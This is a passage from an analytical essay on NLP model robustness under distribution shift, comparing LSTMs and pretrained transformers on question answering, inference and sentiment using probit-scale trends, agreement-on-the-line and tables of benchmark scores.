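2. Convert the Amazon score: Φ⁻¹(0.562) = 0.156.
3. Subtract: 0.745 − 0.156 = 0.589.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Raw drop | SQuAD, probit | Amazon, probit | Probit drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.745 | 0.156 | 0.589 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 1.076 | 0.502 | 0.574 |
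| BERT Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 1.454 | 0.871 | 0.583 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 1.635 | 1.067 | 0.568 |

The raw drop falls by more than half from BiDAF to XLNet-123, while the probit drop stays between 0.57 and 0.59. This happens because a small step on the probit scale changes the score by the step's size times the height of the normal curve at that point. The curve is about 0.36 high midway between BiDAF's two probit values and 0.16 high midway between XLNet-123's. Multiplying these heights by the probit drops gives 0.36 × 0.589 ≈ 0.21 and 0.16 × 0.568 ≈ 0.09, which match the raw drops of 21 and 9 points.

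Subtracting 0.58 from each model's SQuAD probit and converting back gives expected Amazon scores of 56.6, 69.0, 80.9 and 85.4, all within half a point of the measured scores. Some agreement is inevitable because 0.58 comes from these four models, but the same subtraction also works for models outside the table. For SpanBERT, a BERT variant that scores 94.6 on SQuAD, it gives 84.8, exactly the measured score. For Jenga, a weaker model that scores 82.8 on SQuAD, it gives 64.3, compared with a measured 64.1.

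By this measure, BERT Large is no more robust to Amazon reviews than BiDAF. It loses nine fewer points because it starts from a higher score, where the same shift on the probit scale produces a smaller drop in F1. The probit scale is only a convention, though, and F1 is an average of partial credits, not strictly a proportion of successes. The main reason to prefer the probit scale here is that a straight line fits the scores better on it (R² of 0.94) than on the raw scale (0.89).

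### Later tests of the trend

Other researchers have since looked for the same trend in larger and newer sets of models. Awadalla and colleagues evaluated over 350 transformers on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets, including the four new SQuAD sets. The other 11 draw on sources such as English exams from China, medical articles, school science textbooks, film plots and quiz questions paired with web search results. The researchers fine-tuned every weight of some models on SQuAD, trained only a small set of added weights in others, and prompted the rest without any SQuAD training.

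The fully fine-tuned models follow one trend, in which a higher SQuAD score predicts a higher average score on the 15 other datasets. Models trained by updating only a few added weights follow the same trend, as do models fine-tuned with RXF and FreeLB, two methods designed to improve robustness. This is strong evidence for the view, since RXF and FreeLB gave no gain beyond what the models' SQuAD scores would predict.

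Different teams made the datasets, so the drops partly reflect changes in the task. The average trend also doesn't hold for every dataset. On SearchQA, the set of quiz questions, the line is flatter and progress on SQuAD is a weaker guide to progress there. On DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic or counting, fine-tuned models improve quickly only once they pass about 70 F1 on SQuAD. The rule for converting SQuAD scores into scores on another dataset would therefore have to differ by dataset, and on DROP it would have to be nonlinear.

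*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adds newer models and a second task. The experimenters fine-tuned eleven language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, with up to 7 billion parameters. For question answering, they trained on SQuAD and tested on the four new sets. For natural language inference, they trained on MultiNLI and tested on its mismatched genres and on SNLI. In both tasks, models from all the families lie on the same accuracy line, although their pretraining text differed.

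Their main interest was in using the trend to estimate accuracy on new text without any labels. The agreement of two models is the share of examples on which they give the same answer, and measuring it takes only unlabelled text. When accuracy follows a line, agreement often follows one with the same slope a and intercept b:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a·Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b

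A user can therefore fit a and b to the agreement of many pairs of models and then apply them to each model's known ID accuracy. The estimates for SNLI were off by an average of 2.1% or 2.9% of the true accuracy, depending on the version of the method. For the Amazon questions, the error was 3.6% or 4.9%, while a method based on the models' confidence was off by 24%. ID accuracy and a fitted line are enough to predict OOD scores quite closely, at least for fine-tuned models of this kind.

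The two lines do not match as automatically as the equations imply. When the experimenters fine-tuned one pretrained model repeatedly and changed only the order or selection of the training examples, the copies agreed too often on new text, and the agreement line ran too close to the diagonal. Giving each copy a different random output layer fixed this. Agreement also gave unreliable predictions for models used without fine-tuning.

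SNLI, Reddit and Amazon test the trend best because scores drop more on them. Scores hardly fall on the mismatched genres of MultiNLI, the new Wikipedia set or the *New York Times* set, so almost any set of similar models would lie near one line there. The paper suggests that the models may share a line because their pretraining corpora are alike, and contrasts them with image models, whose robustness does depend on the pretraining data. Models pretrained on large amounts of similar text could share a line even if pretraining had a large benefit.

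### Models that leave the line

Individual models can differ widely even with an R² of 0.94, because the SQuAD scores cover a wide range. The next table applies the shift of 0.58 to several entries from Miller and colleagues' results and compares the expected Amazon scores with the measured ones. The expected scores are again the present author's calculations.

| Reader | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1, expected | Amazon F1, measured |
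|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average) | 95.1 | 85.9 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| Delphi | 94.7 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| BERT-INDEPENDENT | 86.7 | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.7 | 70.3 | 66.6 |
| aviqa-v2 (ensemble) | 85.5 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Conductor-net (ensemble) | 85.5 | 68.4 | 62.3 |

The last two entries have the same SQuAD score but differ by 8.0 points on Amazon, well beyond the sampling error of under one point. BERT-INDEPENDENT and the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, a recurrent network from before BERT, also tie on SQuAD, yet the BERT entry scores 5.2 points higher on Amazon, 2.8 on Reddit and 0.9 on the *New York Times*. The comparison between BERT-COMPOUND and the ELMo ensemble favors the ELMo ensemble instead. Two pairs from a leaderboard cannot establish that BERT has a general advantage at equal SQuAD accuracy, but they show that entries scatter too widely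 around the line to rule out an advantage of several points.

XLNet is a different kind of exception. It loses 10.7 F1 points and about 40 exact-match points on the *New York Times* set, while the closely related XLNet-123 loses only 2.2 F1 points. The drop remained after the experimenters standardised the punctuation and special characters, and they found no explanation. A model's accuracy and general design evidently do not guarantee that it will fall on the line. The exact-match scores are also more scattered than the F1 scores, with an R² of 0.83 on the *New York Times* set, compared with 0.97 for F1.

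The human readers are furthest from the line. They match XLNet on SQuAD but lose only 3.0 points on Amazon, so the Amazon questions are not simply too ambiguous to answer. Their result also shows that ID accuracy alone does not determine the drop. For models trained on SQuAD, a score of 95 there roughly implies a drop of nine points or more on Amazon, but this does not hold for the human readers.

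### Training on other data

A different training set can move a model above the line, as it did for Delphi, an entry to the MRQA 2019 shared task. Teams in this competition trained models on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers tested them on twelve others. Miller and colleagues ran five of these models on their new test sets. Delphi and SpanBERT score almost the same on SQuAD (94.7 and 94.6), but Delphi scores higher on Reddit (88.0 against 85.4) and Amazon (87.7 against 84.8). No model trained only on SQuAD scores higher than Delphi on either of these two sets.

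The other four entries gained less. BERT-cased-whole-word scores 93.4 on SQuAD and 82.9 on Amazon, close to the 93.3 and 82.5 of a tuned BERT Large trained only on SQuAD. Its lead on Reddit is somewhat larger, at 84.0 to 82.2. The experimenters concluded that additional data helps some models substantially and leaves others near the trend. Delphi differs from the other entries in more than its data, so the comparison does not show which part of its design was responsible for its larger gain. All five entries fall well short of the human scores on Reddit and Amazon.

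Awadalla and colleagues found that zero-shot models and in-context learners do better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. Zero-shot models receive only the passage and the question, while in-context learners also see a few solved examples in their input. Neither method changes the model's weights. The best fine-tuned model scores more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context learner, but their average scores on the other datasets are similar. As the researchers increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell.

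These results contradict a strict version of the view, in which the ID score determines the OOD score no matter how a model learned the task. They are weaker evidence against using the view to compare BERT with LSTMs, since both were fully trained on the source dataset. It is also debatable whether SQuAD is "in-distribution" for a zero-shot model. Such a model has never adapted to SQuAD, so it has no SQuAD-specific advantage to lose when the text changes.

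### Evidence from other tasks

Nearly all the support for a common trend comes from extractive question answering. The 2024 study extends the trend to inference, but only for pretrained transformers, and the study with 350 models also contains no LSTMs. As a result, only the SQuAD leaderboard shows many LSTMs and pretrained transformers on the same trend line.

The inference scores from the previous section suggest that the line may not hold between model generations on that task. Applying the same probit arithmetic to three of the six models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI gives a drop of 0.94 for the BiLSTM (86.1% to 55.7%), 0.94 for ESIM (88.0% to 59.2%) and 0.61 for BERT Base (90.4% to 75.5%). If BERT had dropped as far as the two LSTM models, it would have scored about 64% on MultiNLI, more than eleven points below its measured score. Two older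 models are too few to establish a trend, and a steeper line fitted to more models might still pass through BERT's score. But the calculation leaves most of BERT's advantage in place here, whereas it removed the advantage on Amazon questions.

Sentiment poses a similar problem, because models with almost identical ID scores on long film reviews had clearly different scores on short ones. ID accuracy alone can't explain this difference, and pretraining is a natural candidate.

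### From a trend to an explanation

Even where the line fits well, it shows only a correlation across models. Over several years, newer entries on the SQuAD leaderboard tended to score higher, but they also tended to have more pretraining, more parameters and different architectures. Any of these changes could have raised both the SQuAD and Amazon scores. Experimenters also can't raise a model's accuracy directly; they can only do so by changing the model, its data or its training.

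This makes the view easier to reconcile with the other explanations, since pretraining can shrink BERT's drop just by raising its ID accuracy. The view conflicts with the pretraining explanation only if it includes the claim that pretraining gives no further benefit on new text once ID scores are equal. Delphi, the human readers and the zero-shot models all show that how a model or person acquired a skill can affect accuracy on new text, even at the same ID accuracy.

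The line also does not explain the size of the drops. Miller and colleagues tried to predict them from the types of answers, the difference in sentence structure between question and passage, and the kind of reasoning required. On Reddit, where the average loss was 14.0 points, answer types would account for 2 to 3 points and sentence structure for 1.9. The kind of reasoning explained almost nothing. Removing malformed questions from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than a tenth of a point. A BERT model and an LSTM with equal scores may therefore be failing on different Amazon questions for different reasons, and their positions on the line would not show this.

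## The view that pretraining explains the smaller drops

Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea that pretrained transformers do better on OOD text simply because they are more accurate "a flawed explanation". They argue that higher accuracy does not reliably shrink the gap between ID and OOD scores, and cite earlier work on image classifiers and parsers. This argument is weak by itself, because the explanation does not require more accurate models to have smaller gaps. The film-review experiment is a more serious problem for the explanation, because it includes several models with nearly equal ID scores but very different OOD scores.

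### Equal accuracy on IMDb, unequal accuracy on SST-2

After training on IMDb, the LSTM with GloVe vectors and BERT Base score 91.3% and 91.8% there, but 79.9% and 87.6% on SST-2. BERT's half-point head start could explain a small part of this 7.7-point gap. To find out how much, suppose that BERT had dropped as far as the LSTM on the probit scale:

1. The LSTM's drop is Φ⁻¹(0.913) − Φ⁻¹(0.799) = 1.360 − 0.838 = 0.522.
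2. BERT starts at Φ⁻¹(0.918) = 1.392, so the same drop would take it to 0.870.
3. Φ(0.870) = 0.808, which gives an expected score of 80.8%.

The head start therefore accounts for about 0.9 points, leaving 6.8 points. Sampling error cannot explain the remainder, because each score would have a standard error of less than one point on the standard SST-2 test set of 1,821 reviews. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out.

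The size of BERT's advantage also depends on which older model it is compared with. If BERT had dropped as far as the ConvNet with word2vec vectors, it would have scored 84.3%, which leaves only 3.3 points unexplained. The next table gives the probit drop for all ten models.

| Model | IMDb (training source) | SST-2 | Probit drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 83.5 | 77.5 | 0.22 |
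| Average of word2vec vectors | 84.8 | 68.5 | 0.55 |
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 78.3 | 0.29 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 89.9 | 63.7 | 0.93 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 91.0 | 83.0 | 0.39 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 91.0 | 80.0 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 91.3 | 79.9 | 0.52 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 0.24 |
| BERT Large | 92.9 | 88.6 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 | 0.24 |

The three transformers have almost the same probit drop, and every LSTM and ConvNet has a larger one, which fits the pretraining view. The bag of words and the average of GloVe vectors fit it less well, because they drop about as little as the transformers even though neither uses a pretrained network. An LSTM or ConvNet, whose layers start from random values, may learn patterns specific to long reviews. A very simple model cannot represent such patterns, and a pretrained model may rely on them less. However, the average of word2vec vectors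 is just as simple, and its probit drop is 0.55.

The argument also holds for only one direction of the shift between SST-2 and IMDb. When the models are trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the probit drop is 0.23 for the LSTM with GloVe vectors and 0.25 for BERT Base. BERT scores 5.4 points higher on IMDb, but its higher in-distribution accuracy is enough to explain that lead.

### How pretraining could help

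The simplest proposal is that pretraining covers words and phrases missing from the labelled data. A few thousand labelled film reviews contain only some of the words and phrases used in restaurant reviews or tweets. A pretraining corpus contains many more, so the model has a useful representation of most words before it trains on any labelled examples.

Word vectors provide much the same vocabulary coverage, so it does little to separate BERT from an LSTM with GloVe vectors. *Contextual Embeddings* (2020) compares GloVe and BERT representations on seven tasks. It splits each task's validation examples at the median in three ways: by text complexity, by ambiguity, and by how many words were missing from the training data. BERT's lead over GloVe was larger on the more complex or ambiguous half in 11 of 14 comparisons, but larger on the half with more unseen words in only 2 of 7. These examples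 came from the same source as the training data, so they are indirect evidence about domain shift, but they suggest that BERT's advantage comes mostly from how it handles context.

Context matters under domain shift because the same word can be positive in one domain and negative in another. "Cold" is praise for a beer and a complaint about a soup. GloVe has one vector for both uses, so the layers above it must learn from the labelled reviews how neighbouring words change the meaning. If those reviews are all about films, the layers are trained on little text about food. BERT's layers have already learned from books and Wikipedia how words modify one another.

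Pretraining may also change which patterns a classifier relies on. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tests this with artificial sentences and ambiguous tasks. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither property. A classifier can get every training example right by using either property. Each test sentence has only one of the two properties and comes from a different template, so the predictions show which property the classifier relies on. Each of the 20 tasks pairs a linguistic property with a surface property such as capitalisation or sentence length.

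The experimenters ran these tasks on RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and on the public RoBERTa Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Only the public model consistently preferred the linguistic rule, though it still often used the surface rule. They then added a few training examples that fit only the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to it when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. Most of the models could learn either property when it was the only one that fit the labels, so the extra pretraining mainly changed which one they preferred. A preference for grammar over single words should help on a new domain, where a word that predicted the label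 may disappear while the grammar stays the same. These results are evidence for that mechanism, but real reviews are much messier than the test sentences, so the size of the effect can't be estimated from them.

Another proposal is that a pretrained model needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy, so it has fewer chances to pick up the dataset's quirks. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, give the example of the word "cat" in SNLI, which happens to predict the label "contradiction". A model trained only on SNLI examples that don't contain "cat" cannot learn this association.

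### Quantity of text alone

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that the amount of pretraining text can't explain robustness on its own, because models with GloVe vectors would then be the most robust. GloVe's vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT's pretraining text has only about 3 billion. Even counting all of its roughly 40 passes through that text, BERT processed about 130 billion words, less than a sixth of GloVe's total.

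The number of pretrained values does not explain the difference either. The GloVe version trained on 840 billion tokens has a 300-number vector for each of its 2.2 million vocabulary entries, according to Stanford NLP, which distributes it. That makes 660 million pretrained values, six times the number of parameters in BERT Base. But these vectors represent words individually and don't specify how to combine them.

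The objection therefore rules out the amount of pretraining data as a sufficient cause, but leaves open what else about BERT's pretraining matters. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the diversity of the text and the self-supervised task, in which the model predicts hidden parts of its input. Their support for both comes from computer vision, and GloVe was also trained on unlabelled, very diverse web text. A better-supported difference is that BERT's whole network is pretrained. But this explanation also involves the architecture, since pretraining a whole transformer differs from pretraining a whole LSTM.

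### The same network with more pretraining text

Comparing GloVe with BERT changes both the network and the pretraining. Liu, Kumar and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied the amount of pretraining text, using RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. The models come from *Learning Which Features Matter*, and their pretraining text comes from Wikipedia and self-published books on the website Smashwords. All have 12 layers and 125 million parameters, but some training settings, such as batch size, differ.

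More pretraining usually raises ID accuracy, so a direct comparison would mix its effect on robustness with the effect of a higher starting score. Liu, Kumar and colleagues separated the two as follows:

1. They took subsamples of different sizes from the labelled training data and fine-tuned the model on each. They tuned the settings again for every subsample and kept the version with the best ID score.
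2. They plotted each version's OOD score against its ID score and interpolated between the points to get a curve.
3. They did the same for a model with a different amount of pretraining and compared the two curves at the same ID score.

Suppose a model with little pretraining reaches 84% ID and 78% OOD accuracy with 1,000 labelled examples, and 88% and 81% with 4,000. Interpolating between these points gives 79.5% OOD accuracy at 86% ID accuracy. If a model with more pretraining has 82% OOD accuracy at 86% ID accuracy, it is 2.5 points more robust in the sense used here. It may also need fewer labelled examples to reach 86% ID accuracy, which Liu, Kumar and colleagues call higher sample efficiency.

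Their experiments cover 14 datasets. For inference, they trained on either MultiNLI or SNLI, then tested on the other and on MedNLI, a clinical dataset. For sentiment, they trained on one of IMDb, SST-2 or Amazon reviews of films and television and tested on another. For question answering, they trained on SQuAD or NaturalQuestions and tested on datasets that included the four new SQuAD test sets, quiz questions and biomedical questions.

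More pretraining text raised sample efficiency on all three tasks. At equal ID accuracy, it also raised the average OOD score in inference and sentiment analysis, but made no clear difference to the average in question answering. The question answering result agrees with the common trend across SQuAD models, though more pretraining did help on the shift from SQuAD to the biomedical questions of BioASQ.

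This experiment is better evidence for the pretraining view than any comparison between BERT and an LSTM, because differences in architecture and size cannot explain the gains. It also shows that pretraining can do more than raise ID accuracy, at least on two of the tasks. But it compares less pretraining with more and includes no model without pretraining, so it does not show how much of BERT's total advantage over an LSTM comes from pretraining.

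The experiment also stops at 1 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion and RoBERTa on about 30 billion. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, studied the same family of models and found that different abilities need very different amounts of text. Simple classifiers that predict grammatical and semantic properties from a model's internal vectors reached 90% of their possible improvement with under 20 million words of pretraining text. In a test of grammatical judgement, models pretrained on 100 million words came within nine points of humans, and further text added only six points. On a set of harder language-understanding tasks, however, scores mostly rose fastest beyond 1 billion words and were still rising at 30 billion. If robustness in question answering depends on abilities that need this much text,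 such as common-sense knowledge, this experiment would miss much of pretraining's effect.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues also give reason to doubt that pretrained models are robust because they learn less from the labelled domain. They fine-tuned BERT Base with prompts, which present the task as a sentence with a blank to fill. This raised both sample efficiency and average robustness when labelled examples were scarce, but the benefit disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and about 130 for sentiment. Models that used prompts with no labelled examples were no more robust than prompt-tuned models at the same ID score, and some were less so. Awadalla and colleagues found an advantage for such zero-shot models in question answering, so the benefit of avoiding labelled data seems to depend on the task.

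### RoBERTa against BERT Large

Hendrycks and colleagues cite RoBERTa's smaller losses as evidence that more diverse pretraining data improves robustness, since the amount of data is one of the largest differences between RoBERTa and BERT Large. On the probit scale, RoBERTa drops by 0.24 and BERT Large by 0.33 from SST-2 to IMDb, but the drops are nearly equal from IMDb to SST-2, at 0.24 and 0.26. RoBERTa's higher score in the second case therefore comes mostly from its higher in-distribution accuracy.

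The two models also differ in many ways besides their data. Liu, Ott and colleagues trained intermediate versions of RoBERTa that show how much each change adds to in-distribution scores. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Pretraining text | SQuAD F1 | MultiNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | Books and Wikipedia | 90.9 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, new training recipe | Books and Wikipedia | 93.6 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
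| With more text | All five sources (160GB) | 94.0 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| With five times as many steps | All five sources (160GB) | 94.6 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

RoBERTa scores 3.6 points higher than BERT Large on MultiNLI. The tenfold increase in text accounts for 0.3 of those points, the additional training steps for 0.9, and all the other changes to BERT's training for 2.4. Even the first version of RoBERTa in the table processed about three times as many text sequences as BERT Large, and the final version about sixteen times as many. The benefit of more text may depend on longer training, so the 0.3 points could understate it.

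These are scores on familiar text, and the experimenters did not test the intermediate versions on new domains, so RoBERTa's robustness could come from its varied data, its longer training or another part of its pretraining. Liu, Ott and colleagues note that their experiments increase the size and diversity of the data together. The models pretrained on 10 million to 1 billion tokens all draw on the same two kinds of text, so they give clearer evidence about quantity but none about diversity.

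RoBERTa does not always transfer better than BERT. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) trains both models to distinguish human from machine-written text and tests them on five new kinds of text. With human and machine text weighted equally, BERT's average accuracy is 79.6% and RoBERTa's is 77.9%. The differences are much larger on some domains. BERT leads on Wikipedia by 87.4% to 68.9%, while RoBERTa leads on arXiv papers by 92.3% to 69.4%. On Wikipedia, RoBERTa wrongly labels about half of the human texts as machine-written. More pretraining data evidently does not prevent a decision threshold that works in one domain from failing in another.

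### Exposure to the new domain during pretraining

A sceptic might object that a pretrained model has often already seen text from the "new" domain. This concern is most serious for RoBERTa, whose pretraining text includes 63 million English news articles and a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. That could be why RoBERTa's performance didn't drop between the two news outlets in ReCoRD, while BERT Large, which was pretrained without a news corpus, did worse on the Daily Mail after training on CNN.

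Exposure to similar text is a much weaker explanation for BERT's results on film reviews, because BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and neither is a collection of reviews. Wikipedia's articles on films do quote critics, so some phrases from SST-2 may occur there, but without the labels. GloVe's vectors come from Common Crawl, a web crawl that probably contains far more reviews. If exposure to reviews were the main cause, the GloVe models should have transferred better from IMDb to SST-2 than BERT did. Liu, Kumar and colleagues also found gains in sentiment analysis with models pretrained only on Wikipedia and books.

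Exposure is also compatible with the pretraining view, since it is one way pretraining could help. But it makes it harder to conclude that pretrained models will cope with text unlike anything in their corpus. A direct test would remove all text of the target kind from the corpus, repeat the pretraining and measure the change in the OOD score. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Liu, Kumar and colleagues did this.

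### Noisy labels

The other objection comes from Mishra and colleagues, who report that pretrained transformers are less robust than older models when some training labels are wrong. They flipped 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDb and left the test labels unchanged. In their summary by type of model, flipping 30% of the labels lowers the LSTMs from 86.3% to 82.9% and the transformers from 94.3% to 80.4%.

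The summary exaggerates the contrast because it takes the best model of each type at each noise level. The 94.3% is RoBERTa's score, while the 80.4% is BERT Base's, which was 91.4% without noise. The detailed results are also inconsistent. At 30% noise, one table lists RoBERTa at 88.7% and BERT Large at 88.0%, both higher than any LSTM, but another lists them at 69.8% and 72.5%, well below the LSTMs. With 70% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa scores 50.9%, about the same as with labels flipped at random, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of pretraining.

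The robustness measure is also a problem because it divides the change in noise by the change in accuracy and averages the results, so a step in which accuracy barely changes can dominate the average. At 30% noise, the accuracy of the model that sums word2vec vectors falls only from 80.8% to 80.5%, a ratio of about 130, while the word2vec LSTM loses 3.3 points, a ratio of about 9. A weak model that hardly responds to its training labels can therefore get a very high robustness score.

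An experiment on another task, however, suggests that pretraining does make models more robust. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in news text after randomly changing some labels. With 30% noise, its validation score fell by only 0.9% if training stopped early enough. BERT first learned the general patterns, then its performance stayed level for several passes through the data before it memorised the wrong labels. A model with the same architecture but random starting weights had no such plateau and began to fit the wrong labels at once, which isolates the effect of pretraining. RoBERTa was even more resistant to noise than BERT, whereas Mishra and colleagues rank it below BERT Base.

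However, random label changes are not much like real annotators' mistakes. *NoiseBench* (2024), which also studies the recognition of names in text, compares simulated errors with real ones from crowdworkers, automatic labelling and language models. Models memorised the simulated errors late, as Tänzer and colleagues had found, but memorised the real errors immediately. Pretrained models' resistance to random noise may therefore help little with ordinary annotation mistakes.

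Mishra and colleagues describe their finding as a single counterexample to the claim that pretrained transformers are always more robust. Even if the finding is correct, a model that is sensitive to wrong labels can still transfer well when the labels are right.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent experiments confirm that the drop can vary widely even when pretraining is the same. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) fine-tunes BERT on one kind of text and tests it on others, averaging over eight training runs. A model trained on IMDb scores 91.3 F1 points on IMDb, 91.3 on Amazon reviews, 84.1 on hotel reviews and 69.0 on tweets. A model trained on hotel reviews scores 96.3 on its own domain but 73.0 on IMDb. Pretraining is identical throughout, so the size of the drop must depend heavily on the labelled data and the target domain.

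*Baszta* (2026) fine-tunes HerBERT, a Polish BERT-type model, to assign safety labels to text and compares it directly with older methods. These baselines use TF-IDF, a version of the bag of words that gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. They also include short word and character sequences. The outside test set is Gadzi Język. Macro scores give each label equal weight, while micro scores pool all decisions, so common labels count for more.

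| Model | Macro, validation | Macro, Gadzi Język | Micro, validation | Micro, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.868 | 0.462 | 0.883 | 0.642 |
| TF-IDF with naive Bayes | 0.717 | 0.393 | 0.763 | 0.690 |
| HerBERT | 0.911 | 0.496 | 0.959 | 0.778 |

By the macro score, HerBERT is no more robust than logistic regression, losing 0.415 on the new text against 0.406. By the micro score, it loses 0.181 against 0.241, and its lead almost doubles. HerBERT's better transfer may therefore be limited to the common labels. Its scores on the new text also depend on the choice of decision threshold. *Baszta* describes the task as largely lexical, meaning that individual words and short phrases largely determine the label. A pretrained model's handling of context helps less on such a task, and a linear classifier that trains in seconds comes within 3.4 points of HerBERT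 on the macro score.

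## The view that architecture explains the smaller drops

In an LSTM, the first word of a 200-word review affects the prediction only if the memory retains some information about it through about 200 updates. In a transformer, every layer connects the first word directly to the last. When a task involves two sentences, BERT can also compare any word in one with any word in the other. On the architectural view, these abilities help a transformer learn what the labels really depend on, while an LSTM or ConvNet relies on local phrases peculiar to the training domain.

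For single texts, the argument about distance fits the evidence poorly. If BERT's main advantage were its ability to connect distant words, that advantage should be clearest on long texts. In the film-review experiment, it was clearest on the one-line remarks of SST-2, which are short enough for an LSTM to handle. On the full-length reviews of IMDb, BERT's higher ID accuracy was enough to explain its lead over the LSTM with GloVe vectors. Self-attention might still help a model learn from long reviews, but a model does not need it to read short ones. The argument about sentence pairs has more support.

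### Encoding two sentences together or separately

In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, the gap between old and new models was largest on sentence similarity, where only the older models encoded the two sentences separately. Given "A man is slicing a tomato" and "A man is cutting a tomato", BERT receives both sentences at once and can match "slicing" with "cutting". A model that encodes them separately has to reduce each sentence to a vector without any information about the other. The details worth keeping depend on the domain, so a vector that separates image captions well may separate news headlines badly.

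This handicap comes from the experimental set-up and is not a necessary difference between LSTMs and transformers. ESIM is an LSTM network that compares the words of two sentences, and a transformer can encode sentences separately. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) passed each sentence separately through the same pretrained BERT, averaged the output vectors and trained the network so that the cosine between the two averages matched human ratings.

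They then compared this version with ordinary BERT on 6,000 pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. In one experiment, the models trained on all three topics, and in the other, they trained on two and were tested on the third. The scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100.

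| Model | Topic included in training | Topic not included | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, joint encoding | 74.84 | 57.23 | 17.61 |
| BERT Base, separate encoding | 74.13 | 50.65 | 23.48 |
| BERT Large, joint encoding | 76.38 | 60.34 | 16.04 |
| BERT Large, separate encoding | 75.93 | 53.10 | 22.83 |

Separate encoding lowers the score by less than one point on familiar topics and by about seven points on a new one. Both columns are scores on the same topics, so the difference between them is closer to a target drop than to a source drop, and part of it comes from the smaller training set in the second experiment. But these conditions are the same for both kinds of encoding, so the extra loss of six to seven points is a fair estimate of how much separate encoding adds to the drop here.

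The contrast in the STS-B results is therefore larger than it would have been if every model had encoded the sentences in the same way, but how much larger is uncertain. The word2vec LSTM's mean drop was about 38 points greater than BERT Base's, and a penalty of seven points would explain less than a fifth of that. The penalty could be bigger for an LSTM, whose layers start from random values and are trained on only part of STS-B's 5,749 training pairs.

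Another of Reimers and Gurevych's comparisons suggests that much of the gap would remain. InferSent and their BERT-based model both encode sentences separately and learned from SNLI and MultiNLI without any similarity ratings. Across seven similarity datasets, InferSent, a BiLSTM with GloVe vectors, averages 65.0, and the BERT-based model averages 74.9. The encoding cannot explain this ten-point lead, but either pretraining or self-attention could. Pretraining still needs to be combined with suitable training on sentence pairs. Without that training, averaging BERT's output vectors scores only 54.8, below the 61.3 for averaging GloVe vectors.

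### Crossing architecture with pretraining

To separate the effects of architecture and pretraining, an experimenter needs four kinds of model:

| | Pretrained word vectors at most | Whole network pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent or convolutional network | LSTM, ConvNet, ESIM | ELMo, pretrained convolutions |
| Transformer | BERT with random starting weights | BERT, RoBERTa |

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a pretrained LSTM or a transformer without pretraining. Suppose that on some shift an LSTM without pretraining loses 12 points and BERT loses 4. If a pretrained LSTM also lost 4 and a transformer without pretraining lost 12, pretraining would explain the whole difference. If the pretrained LSTM lost 12 and the transformer without pretraining lost 4, architecture would explain it. If both lost 12, neither change would help by itself, and the smaller drop would require a transformer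 and pretraining together.

A complete test would compare transformers and LSTMs of similar size, each with and without pretraining. All four models would use the same labelled data, and the two pretrained models would use the same unlabelled text. Existing experiments cover pretrained LSTMs and transformers without pretraining separately, often with different tasks and measures.

### Transformers without pretraining

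Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, compared the ordinary pretrained BERT Base with ESIM and with a BERT Base trained from random starting weights. They trained one group of models for inference on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, the challenge set in which overlapping words are a misleading clue. They trained another group to recognise paraphrases in pairs of Quora questions and tested it on PAWS, whose question pairs have nearly the same words but often different meanings.

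| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, random start | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
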